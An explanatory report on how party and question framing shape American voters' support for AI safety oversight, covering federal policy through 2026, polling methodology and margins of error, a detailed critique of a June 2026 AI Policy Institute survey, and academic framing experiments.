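# Party, framing and American voters' support for AI safety oversight

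## What voters are asked about, and how a frame is measured

AI safety oversight means government rules or reviews meant to catch serious dangers in advanced AI models, such as help with cyberattacks or behaviour that the developers cannot control. It became a subject of national politics in the United States in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT brought AI into ordinary use. Pollsters have asked voters about it ever since, and they usually find large majorities of both parties in favour. Some supporters describe it as a defence against foreign hackers and others as a protection for consumers, while critics call it a handicap in the race with China. Whether these descriptions change voters' answers, and which voters they affect, depends partly on politics and partly on how surveys work.

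### What "oversight" means in American policy

"Oversight" covers arrangements that differ greatly in force. The mildest is voluntary testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models by agreement with the companies that build them. It cannot require a company to submit a model or delay a release. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

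Required review before release would be much stronger. A developer would have to let the government or an independent auditor examine a powerful model before customers could use it. After a bad result, some proposals would only make the company report it, while others would keep the model off the market until the company fixed the problem, which amounts to requiring a licence.

Under company standards, an AI developer writes down which tests it will run and which safeguards it will apply, and largely checks its own compliance. Governments can encourage this, as the White House did in September 2026, without writing any rules themselves.

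A voter who hears "safety testing" may picture any of these. Someone who agrees that the government should make sure powerful AI is safe before release may imagine an inspector who can block the release, but the closest thing in federal policy is a company lending its model to officials for a few weeks. Politicians in both parties can truthfully say they support testing, so a poll question that mentions only "testing" leaves out most of what they disagree about.

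### Where party leaders have stood

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests, but they did not need permission to release anything. The order also covered privacy, algorithmic discrimination and labour disruption, according to the summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

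Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. On 23 July 2025 his administration published its AI Action Plan, a roadmap for keeping American leadership in AI. Three executive orders came with it, on ideologically neutral AI for federal agencies, on data centres and on AI exports, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. None of the three dealt with safety testing. The plan itself, however, left CAISI the job of evaluating advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. Testing survived the change of party under a security label. (Trump's order of December 2025 against state AI laws belongs to the separate fight over preemption, meaning federal action that stops states from making their own AI rules.)

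In early May 2026, the *New York Times* reported that White House officials were considering a working group that could oversee the testing of powerful models before release. The report came after Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the news. In its statement, *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), it treated the idea as an admission that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate".

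Officials drafted an order and invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May, but Trump called it off hours beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported that he told reporters the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The draft described the government's prescreening of AI products as voluntary, according to The Washington Times (2026), so Trump apparently thought even optional review might weaken that lead.

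Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, without a ceremony. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of early access, and the final text allows 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the review process. They finished on time, a White House official told reporters for Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. The administration had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's worry is presumably that a company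 with a lot to lose in Washington cannot comfortably decline a voluntary test. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is true while the framework stays secret.

### How things stand in December 2026

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is narrower than most news accounts suggest. Officials run a classified benchmark of models' cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Dangers outside cybersecurity, such as help with biological weapons, do not affect that decision. A developer may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". CAISI is not named, although its parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role. A separate clause rules out reading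 the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Trump added company standards on 29 September, when six firms (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, which may eventually complicate poll wording. On 3 December the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding. One deadline gives the companies until the end of the month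 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor's report.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed six principles on 7 October to guide laws and executive action on "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Her plan includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

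Pressure for binding rules also comes from outside the parties. In a letter of 16 September to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory federal standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states can exceed. The signatories include Public Citizen, a left-leaning group, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

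So the parties' leaders mostly disagree about whether oversight should be compulsory. Republican voters in particular have received mixed signals from their own president, who revoked one order, cancelled the signing of another and then signed a milder version of it. They could see him as an opponent of oversight or as its sponsor, depending on which of these events they heard about.

### Frames, cues and gaps

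A frame is the consideration that a question or message emphasizes, such as national security, consumer protection or competition with China. The framing effect is the change in support when the frame changes but the policy stays the same. If one question proposes voluntary testing "to stop foreign hackers" and another proposes mandatory testing "to protect consumers", the difference between the answers does not measure the framing effect, because the policy also changed.

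A party cue is information that a party or its leader backs or opposes a policy. People often encounter frames and cues together. For example, people who read in May that Trump had cancelled the signing because of China received both, so any who then became less supportive of AI reviews could have been reacting to either. Researchers separate the two by showing some respondents the argument without the politician's name.

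The party gap is support among Democrats minus support among Republicans, in percentage points, so a positive gap means Democrats are more favourable. Total support alone can mislead. Suppose, for example, that the electorate is 40% Democratic, 40% Republican and 20% independent, and a pollster asks about the same testing rule in two wordings.

| | Consumer protection wording | National security wording |
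|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 82% | 68% |
| Republicans | 66% | 80% |
| Independents | 74% | 74% |
| All voters | 74% | 74% |
| Party gap | +16 | −12 |

The change in wording moved support by 14 points in each party, in opposite directions, and reversed which party's voters were more favourable. The "all voters" row doesn't show this because the two shifts offset each other. This is an example of sorting by frame, where a change of frame alters which party's voters are more favourable, even if total support barely moves.

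Polarization is the growth of the party gap over time on the same question. Suppose the pollster repeats the consumer protection wording a year later and finds 86% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans in favour, with independents unchanged. The gap has grown from 16 points to 28, though total support has fallen only from 74% to about 72%. If the pollster had also changed the wording, nobody could tell how much of the shift came from time and how much from the frame. Many claims that AI is "becoming partisan" have this problem, because few pollsters repeat a question word for word.

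### How pollsters ask

The cleanest way to measure a framing effect is a split-sample experiment, in which the pollster randomly assigns respondents to groups and shows each group one wording. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would explain comes from the wording. Asking everyone all the wordings in turn is cheaper, but people remember their earlier answers and many try to be consistent, which tends to shrink differences. Others notice the contrast between the questions and exaggerate it in their answers.

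A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two approaches, such as testing models before release even if that slows companies down, or letting companies move fast to stay ahead of China. It can be more informative than a question that asks only for support or opposition, which lets people approve of safety without considering tradeoffs. But it can also create an artificial conflict, because testing does not have to slow companies down much. A voter may sincerely support a testing rule in one question and choose speed in the next, so getting 80% support in the first and 55% in the second does not mean that 25% of voters changed their minds.

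How respondents are recruited also matters. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, for example from lists of addresses or registered voters. Members of an opt-in panel sign up themselves, usually for small rewards, and the pollster then adjusts the sample to resemble the electorate. That adjustment cannot fully correct for whatever makes people join panels, and some members answer carelessly and tend to say yes. Opt-in samples are therefore weaker evidence of the level of support than of the effect of a wording, because panel members can still be randomly assigned to different wordings.

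Advocacy polls are paid for or designed by groups that campaign on the question. Even when the fieldwork is competent, the sponsor chooses the questions, the arguments for each side and often which results to publish, so a comparison between two wordings in the same poll deserves more trust than a headline figure.

### How large a difference has to be

Pollsters normally report a margin of error for the whole sample. In 95 surveys out of 100, the result should fall within that many points of the true figure, if chance in the selection of respondents is the only source of error. With 1,000 respondents and support near 50%, the margin is about 3 points. Comparing two groups requires a larger one:

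Margin of error of a difference = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in favour in the two groups, written as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. The formula adds the two groups' squared standard errors under the root, so the difference between two groups of equal size is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either group's share.

In the invented poll, 1,000 respondents are split evenly between the wordings, so each wording reaches 500 people, of whom 200 are Republicans. Republican support differs by 14 points between the wordings, with a margin of about 8.6 points by the formula, so the difference is probably real. A 7-point difference could easily be chance, even though it is more than twice the headline margin. The change in the party gap, from +16 to −12, has a margin of about 12 points because it involves four groups of 200 and so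 four terms under the root. Sorting by frame is therefore harder to detect than an ordinary framing effect, and a poll of ordinary size will miss modest cases.

The formula assumes separate groups of people. In a forced choice, where the same n respondents supply both figures, the margin on one option's lead over another is 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n ). A 50% to 30% result among 1,000 people is a lead of 20 points, give or take 5.4. That margin is well above the roughly 3 points for each percentage alone because one person who switches sides changes both percentages.

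Weighting widens all of these margins. Samples rarely match the electorate, so a pollster with too few young men, for example, counts each one as more than one person and counts members of overrepresented groups as less than one. The estimate then depends more heavily on fewer people. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, replaces the number of respondents with an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each respondent's weight. If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and half have 1.5, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250, so the effective sample size is 800. Margins grow by about 12%, which raises the margin for the Republican comparison from 8.6 points to 9.6. The approximation is rough because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. Many pollsters publish only the margin for the full sample, so a reader who wants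 to compare Republicans across two wordings has to find the subgroup sizes and do this arithmetic.

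## One survey, several wordings: the AI Policy Institute poll of June 2026

Pollsters seldom ask the same voters about AI oversight in several different ways, but the AI Policy Institute, a Washington organization that polls Americans about AI, did so on 10 and 11 June 2026. It asked 1,007 likely voters eight questions about testing, reviews and safety standards for advanced models. Majorities of both parties chose oversight on every question, but the party gap varied with the question, from 9 points higher support among Republicans (−9) to 12 points higher among Democrats (+12).

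### The sponsor and its sample

The institute recruited respondents through Cint Exchange, which supplies opt-in web panels. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, questions designed to catch careless respondents. The margin of error for the whole sample was 4.2 points, according to the AI Policy Institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

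In that write-up the institute describes its work as independent research, but its publicity favours regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a release about two earlier surveys, includes a statement that voters "want lawmakers to act" on the risks of AI. Campaigners also use the institute's numbers. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), for example, cites an August 2023 survey in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The institute's staff wrote the June questions and chose what to emphasize, so it makes sense to read the survey as cautiously as an advocacy poll. However, the institute published every question in full, with the answers broken down by party, vote, age and race. Most advocacy groups publish less, and nobody could check the institute's conclusions without those tables.

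In 2023 the institute also paid YouGov, a large polling company, to repeat some of its questions word for word, and it says the results matched closely. This is some reassurance about the panel, though YouGov's respondents are volunteers too. It is less reassuring about the questions, since both pollsters asked the same ones.

### What respondents read

Three of the eight questions asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal, after one argument for it and one against. The full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

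In the question on national-security testing, respondents read that the federal government had been working with major companies so that its experts could test models before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. They also read that critics thought this could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow down American AI.

Respondents to the question on formal review read that some White House officials were considering an executive order to set up a more formal review process. Supporters wanted the government to check powerful systems "just like other products that could affect public safety", while opponents warned of red tape. The premise was out of date because Trump had signed his order eight days earlier, and it made review voluntary.

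The last of the three was about a bill in Congress that would require companies to run safety tests before release. The argument in favour was that tests would prevent large-scale harm and stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology. The argument against was that they would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

The other five questions were forced choices between more oversight and less:

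- Required government review before release, or voluntary review. Respondents saw no arguments for either.
- More focus on safety review, or more focus on "AI opportunity", meaning no new review requirements and help for American companies to develop AI quickly. The introduction mentioned both foreign competitors and national security risks.
- A formal review process, which the introduction compared to the way "new drugs are reviewed", or light-touch oversight, in which companies mostly test their own models and the government steps in after something goes wrong.
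- Safety standards that the government sets and checks, or standards that companies write and check themselves.
- Mandatory guardrails against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control, or no regulation of AI systems at all, with users responsible for any illegal activity.

The table shows the share choosing the oversight side of each question, ordered by party gap. The last column is the margin of error of that gap, calculated in the next part.

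| Question | Format | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | All | Party gap | Margin of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National-security testing | Support/oppose | 56% | 65% | 56% | 59% | −9 | ±9.8 |
| Formal review | Support/oppose | 64% | 66% | 65% | 65% | −2 | ±9.6 |
| Required pre-release tests | Support/oppose | 72% | 72% | 69% | 71% | 0 | ±9.0 |
| Guardrails over no regulation | Forced choice | 82% | 77% | 74% | 78% | +5 | ±8.1 |
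| Government-led over company-led standards | Forced choice | 67% | 61% | 57% | 62% | +6 | ±9.7 |
| Required over voluntary review | Forced choice | 70% | 62% | 62% | 65% | +8 | ±9.5 |
| Safety review over AI opportunity | Forced choice | 74% | 62% | 70% | 69% | +12 | ±9.3 |
| Review similar to that of new drugs, over light touch | Forced choice | 76% | 64% | 63% | 68% | +12 | ±9.2 |

The institute also made respondents choose between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. Democrats chose the ban by 73% to 11% and Republicans by 56% to 24%, a 17-point party gap in support. When the choice was between the ban and guardrails, 64% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans preferred guardrails. The majority for a ban over no regulation is therefore a poor measure of how many people want a ban.

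Support was highest on three statements about human control, which respondents could only agree or disagree with:

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 88% | 83% | 86% | 86% |
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 87% | 82% | 82% | 84% |
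| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 84% | 83% | 79% | 82% |

These statements are easy to agree with because the institute attached no drawback or objection to any of them. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so a person who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to deal with it anyway has no good answer. The institute acknowledges that it did not specify how an off switch would work. The term could mean anything from a company cutting off access to its own model to a federal official with the power to shut down a data centre. Lawmakers in both chambers introduced bills in July that would mandate the ability to shut down the most powerful systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Voters' support for the details of those bills could be quite different from 86%.

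### How much of the party gap is chance

The margin of error of 4.2 points is for the full sample of 1,007 people, but the party gap compares only 362 Democrats with 339 Republicans, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026).

The institute did not publish a design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates an estimate's variance, but the reported margin of error implies one. An unweighted random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007), or about 3.1 points. The reported margin of 4.2 points is 1.36 times as large. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect is 1.36², or about 1.85, and the effective sample size is about 544.

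That is fairly heavy weighting, but it isn't unusual. The same calculation for a May 2026 poll of 1,117 adults by AP-NORC Center (2026), with a margin of 3.8 points, gives about 1.68. The crosstabs partly explain the institute's higher figure. Only 823 of the 1,007 respondents reported voting in 2024. The institute weighted the other 184 down from 18% of the sample to about 5%, so each counts as roughly a quarter of a person. Each of the 55 Hispanic respondents counts as about two people.

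The margin of error for a party gap is then 1.36 times the result of the earlier formula for a difference between two groups. Review similar to that of new drugs has the support of 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans, a 12-point gap with a margin of 9.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 21 points. For national-security testing, the margin is 9.8 points, slightly more than the 9-point gap, so the parties may not differ. The calculation assumes that weighting affects both parties as much as it affects the whole sample, which is only roughly right. If the design effect within the parties were 1.5, the margin on national-security testing would be 8.8 points, and the 9-point gap would be just larger than the margin.

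The 12-point gaps exceed their margins of error, but the poll had eight questions. If the parties agreed completely on all eight and the answers were independent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one gap exceeding its margin by luck. A single 12-point gap in one poll is therefore weak evidence of a party difference.

The swing between questions is firmer. The gap moves 21 points, from −9 on national-security testing to +12 on review similar to that of new drugs. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, the margin of error for that swing would be √(9.8² + 9.2²), or 13.4 points. But the same people answered both, and those who favour one kind of oversight are more likely to favour another, which reduces the margin. A modest correlation of 0.3 would bring it down to about 11 points.

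These two questions are the extremes of the eight asked. Eight questions make 28 pairs, and the largest of 28 swings will look large even if only chance is at work. Dividing the usual 5% error rate by 28, a standard and rather strict correction, raises the threshold for significance to about 21 points if the answers are unrelated and about 18 if the correlation is 0.3. The 21-point swing is therefore probably still significant, though not by much.

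The best evidence comes from each party's separate results. Democratic support rose from 56% to 76% between the two questions, a 20-point change with a margin of error of about 9 points, which remains significant even under the strict correction. Republican support went from 65% to 64%, so almost the whole swing came from Democrats. In the invented example earlier, by contrast, the two parties moved in opposite directions. Republican support was fairly steady, between 61% and 72% on every question except guardrails over no regulation, while Democratic support ranged from 56% to 76%.

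The crosstabs also divide people by how they voted in 2024. On national-security testing, 61% of Trump voters and 60% of Harris voters were in favour, so the Republican lead shrinks to one point. Safety review over AI opportunity was favoured by 60% of Trump voters and 77% of Harris voters, and review similar to that of new drugs by 61% and 77%. These gaps of 17 and 16 points have margins of about 9 points. The forced choices therefore appear to divide the electorate more than the party figures suggest, while the Republican lead on security testing is small and depends on whether voters are grouped by party or by 2024 vote.

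Age divided voters more than either. Only 44% of voters under 35 supported formal review, against 74% of those 65 and older. Even with a margin of error of about 11 points, this gap is much larger than any party gap in the table.

### The institute's claims and its own figures

The institute titled its discussion of party "Partisan differences are negligible". It wrote that Democrats and Republicans were two to six points apart on the "flagship" safety items, and that the widest gap in the whole study was 11 points, on export controls. Its toplines contradict the second claim. The gap was 12 points on two of the review questions and 17 on the choice between a ban and no regulation. (Two questions about local data centres also had gaps above 11.)

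The chart of party differences in the same write-up covers fifteen measures. It leaves out the choice between the ban and no regulation, the two review questions with 12-point gaps, and the choice between required and voluntary review, where the gap was 8 points. All four lean Democratic. The omissions may have an innocent explanation, such as a preference for measures that fit on a short label, but they remove most of the evidence against the chapter's title.

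A separate chart of eight measures has the heading "every oversight measure tested clears 65%" among Republicans. But Republican support was 64% for review similar to that of new drugs, 62% for required review, 62% for safety review over AI opportunity and 61% for government-led standards. The institute printed the 61% figure on the preceding page. It would be accurate to say that at least 61% of Republicans chose oversight on each of the eight main questions, which is still remarkable for a party whose leaders promised to deregulate AI.

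The institute says in its methods section that it used "split-sample experiments" to test several wordings, but the crosstabs don't fit that description. Each of the eight oversight questions has answers from 1,006 or 1,007 people, including 361 or 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. In a split sample, each wording would have reached only some of them. The only questions with fewer respondents asked 2024 voters which candidate they chose and independents which party they lean towards. So everybody answered all eight oversight questions, and their earlier answers may have influenced later ones, either to be consistent or to draw a contrast.

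These problems matter because the headline numbers reach more people than the question wording does. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported the 68% who preferred a review like the one for new drugs as support for a "formal review process". The question directly about formal review got 65%, and the parties were almost level on it.

### Why this is not a clean test of frames

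Neither the national-security frame nor the consumer-protection frame goes with a consistent party gap, so the table does not show that the first appeals to Republicans and the second to Democrats. National security was also prominent in the choice between safety review and AI opportunity, where respondents read about cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, and Democrats were 12 points more favourable. The question about required tests mentioned adversaries, and the parties tied. The consumer-protection argument appeared twice, as a comparison with other products in the question on formal review (a gap of −2) and as the comparison with drugs (+12).

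The format of the question better accounts for the party gap. The gap was zero or leaned Republican in all three support-or-oppose questions, and leaned Democratic in all five forced choices. One likely reason is that the forced choices gave people wary of regulation a respectable alternative. Between 14% and 18% of Republicans opposed the single proposals, but 23% to 25% chose the lighter option in four of the five forced choices. Terms such as "light-touch oversight" and "AI opportunity" are close to how Republican politicians talk about AI.

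Democrats went the other way, with 28% opposing national-security testing and 24% opposing formal review, but only 15% choosing light-touch oversight. Some Democrats who opposed testing may have objected to who would do it. The testing question described what the federal government was already doing under a president whose performance 94% of Democrats disapproved of, and the formal review question mentioned White House officials. Democratic support was 72% when the proposal was a bill in Congress. If the institute asked its questions in the published order, respondents had also rated Joe Biden and Donald Trump just before the first question about AI policy, which may have put party loyalties in their minds. This explanation is plausible, but the poll doesn't test it because the policy changed along with the sponsor. One question described testing by agreement with companies, another a formal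 review and the third a legal requirement.

The objections also differed. Respondents read about government influence over companies in one question and foreign competition in another, but read no objection when choosing between required and voluntary review. Guardrails drew the most support, 78%, against the most extreme alternative on the list. Only a split sample, with some respondents shown the drug comparison and others not, could have isolated the comparison's effect.

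### How other polls compare

Politicians doubt Republicans' support most, but the June poll included only 339 Republicans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted by Morning Consult on 8–10 May, surveyed 750 Republican voters, with a margin of error of 4 points. Of these, 71% preferred that the law require independent security testing for the most advanced systems, 17% preferred that companies test voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards of either kind.

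The June poll found 62% of Republicans in favour of required review, 9 points below the May figure. Most of the gap probably comes from the answer options. In June, respondents could say they were not sure, and 14% of Republicans did, but the May poll had no such option. Among Republicans who made a choice in June, 72% chose required review (62 out of 86). The close match with May's 71% is partly luck, because the May question was about independent testing and the June question was about government review. Still, it suggests that about seven in ten Republicans with an opinion prefer a mandatory system to a voluntary one.

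The May poll has weaknesses of its own. Rocco acknowledged in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals* that the poll's sponsor had sent the White House a letter earlier that week recommending mandatory testing. In the published order, respondents answered a question about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, then two about President Trump's own interest in safeguards, before the one about required testing. Another question made them choose between two quotations from Trump officials, one about letting the private sector "cook" and one about making sure that "things stay safe". The first drew 12%, which is surprisingly high given the wording.

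The same poll described government testing for national security risks as a plan President Trump was considering, and 76% of Republicans supported it. In June, when the institute left out Trump's name and included the critics' case, 65% did. Trump's name, the lack of objections in the earlier wording, or both may explain the difference. The earlier fieldwork also ended eleven days before Trump called off the signing of his order, so Republicans answered after he had sounded open to testing and before he backed away from it. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) led with the 71% on 14 May, while the White House was still deciding what to do.

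In July 2026, 89% of American adults favoured independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). That is 24 points above the institute's figure for formal review, perhaps because an independent reviewer is more popular than a federal one, particularly among people who distrust the current administration, and because the institute's respondents had just read about red tape.

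A University of Maryland group released its own poll a week later, on 20 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*). Nationally, 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI programs, define best practices and enforce regulation, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). The poll also found that 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans supported a government-designed test for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as those on insurance claims, loans or hiring. This is consumer protection, aimed more at bias and privacy than at catastrophe. The party gaps were small, at 6 and 4 points, and Republican support on both questions was higher than on any of the AI Policy Institute's eight.

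The group interviewed the 2,509 adults in its national sample in February, before the arguments over Mythos and Trump's executive order. In the summer it surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, where support for the agency ranged from 76% to 89% among Democrats and from 66% to 85% among Republicans.

This poll is weak evidence of how often the parties agree on AI, because the researchers picked policies that majorities of both had already supported in earlier surveys. The Program for Public Consultation also briefs people on a proposal before asking for their view, so its respondents know more about it than ordinary voters do. Cint, which supplied the institute's sample, was also one of the suppliers for this poll. If the people who join Cint's panels are unusually supportive of regulation, both polls will overstate support for it.

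## Randomised framing experiments by academic researchers

Academic researchers have randomly assigned people to different messages about AI, which the AI Policy Institute did not do in its June 2026 poll. Most have compared hopeful messages with alarming ones, and very few have compared reasons for oversight, such as national security and consumer protection. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of how much a message can change opinion than of which party's voters it influences.

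### Hopeful and alarming messages

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, with 1,936 American adults from a panel that the research organization NORC recruits by random selection. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else. A second group also read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). A third group read instead that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A fourth group read both sentences in random order.

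Participants then gave their views on developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 (least favourable to AI) to 4. The average was 2.59 with the social progress frame, 2.50 with no frame and 2.41 with the Pandora's box frame. Only the difference between the two frames was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers also varied the pictures beside the text, which had no effect by themselves. Average support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the social progress frame with Alexa and Siri to 2.22 among those who saw the Pandora's box frame with film villains such as Skynet. These were the highest and lowest averages of 16 combinations, so the gap between them probably overstates the effect.

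None of this measures support for oversight, since a person can want more AI development and still want the government to test the results. Bingaman and colleagues also did not report whether the frames affected Democrats and Republicans differently.

In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers asked roughly 3,000 Americans directly about regulation. One group first read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another read an article of similar length that covered the same subjects with a negative slant, and a control group read only a definition. The negative article raised the average rating of how important federal regulation is by 0.21 points on a 7-point scale. The positive article did not significantly lower it.

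The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and control participants had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 and 877 in the article groups, perhaps because many hurried readers were removed. If patient readers care more about regulation than hurried ones, these removals would exaggerate the effect of the negative article and hide some of the effect of the positive one. The published results do not include a breakdown by party.

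Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how information about AI's environmental effects changes support for regulating AI companies. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One group read a positive text about how AI could reduce energy use in buildings. Another read a negative text, which included an estimate that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half of each group read that the information came from a scientist and half that it came from the news, which made almost no difference. Participants then rated, from −100 to +100, whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation. The control group averaged about 42. The negative text raised the rating by 5.4 points, and the positive text lowered it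 by 4.2.

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that positive messaging lowered support for regulation, but their evidence for this is weak. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the text had no effect, was 0.069 for the positive text, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the version that credited the news met the threshold. They also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is legitimate because they registered their predictions in advance, but the more common two-sided test would double the p-values, and even the negative text would then narrowly miss the threshold, at 0.054.

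To make the two experiments comparable, the table expresses each effect as a share of the full length of its scale. The beliefs are about AI's effect on society in the 2024 experiment and on the environment in the 2025 one.

| Message | Change in belief that AI's effects are good | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, article on benefits | +7% | Not significant |
| 2024, article on risks | −13% | +3.5% |
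| 2025, text on energy savings | +10% | −2.1% (not significant) |
| 2025, text on energy use | −15% | +2.7% |

Beliefs about AI moved roughly four to five times as far as opinions on regulation. One likely reason is that support for regulation doesn't depend much on thinking AI is harmful. Most people want rules for medicines and aircraft, which they consider useful. A campaign that makes voters more optimistic about AI may therefore do little to turn them against oversight.

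The environmental experiment also suggests that a message has more effect when it gives people a reason for a particular policy. Support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15 points on the 200-point scale after people read about energy savings in buildings, more than three times the change in support for regulation. Similarly, an argument that testing would catch a model capable of cyberattacks could change support for testing more than general praise or alarm about AI does.

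Some critics of AI safety advocates worry that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, a result on the edge of significance after correction for multiple tests.

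People in all groups worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones, so advocates of oversight can probably warn about catastrophe without losing the support of people who care about consumer harms. However, the published article covers beliefs about risk, not support for particular rules or differences between parties.

### When people hear both sides

Voters in a real campaign hear the opposing argument too. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman developed the standard account of what happens then in a series of articles in 2007. They start from a simple model of opinion:

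Opinion = Σ vᵢwᵢ

Here vᵢ is how good or bad a policy looks on consideration i, and wᵢ is the weight the person gives that consideration, with the weights adding up to 1. A frame mostly changes the weights by making one consideration come to mind more easily or seem more relevant, and it need not teach anyone a new fact.

Suppose a voter thinks mandatory testing is very good for stopping cyberattacks (+8) and somewhat bad for American companies (−4). If she weighs the two equally, her opinion of testing is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 4 = +2. A message about cyberattacks might raise the weight on stopping them to 0.75, which gives +5. A message about innovation might raise the weight on companies to 0.75, which gives −1. If she hears both messages and they are equally persuasive, the weights return to 0.5 each and her opinion returns to +2. A pollster who showed her only one message would therefore record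 a large effect that would disappear in a campaign where she heard both.

The model also explains why changing the frame can have very little effect. Suppose another voter rates testing +6 for stopping foreign hackers and +5 for protecting consumers. However the weights shift between the two, his opinion stays between +5 and +6. National security and consumer protection are both reasons in favour of oversight, so switching between them should matter only to people who find one much more convincing than the other. Innovation and competition are usually reasons against oversight, so framing the issue around them could lower support more.

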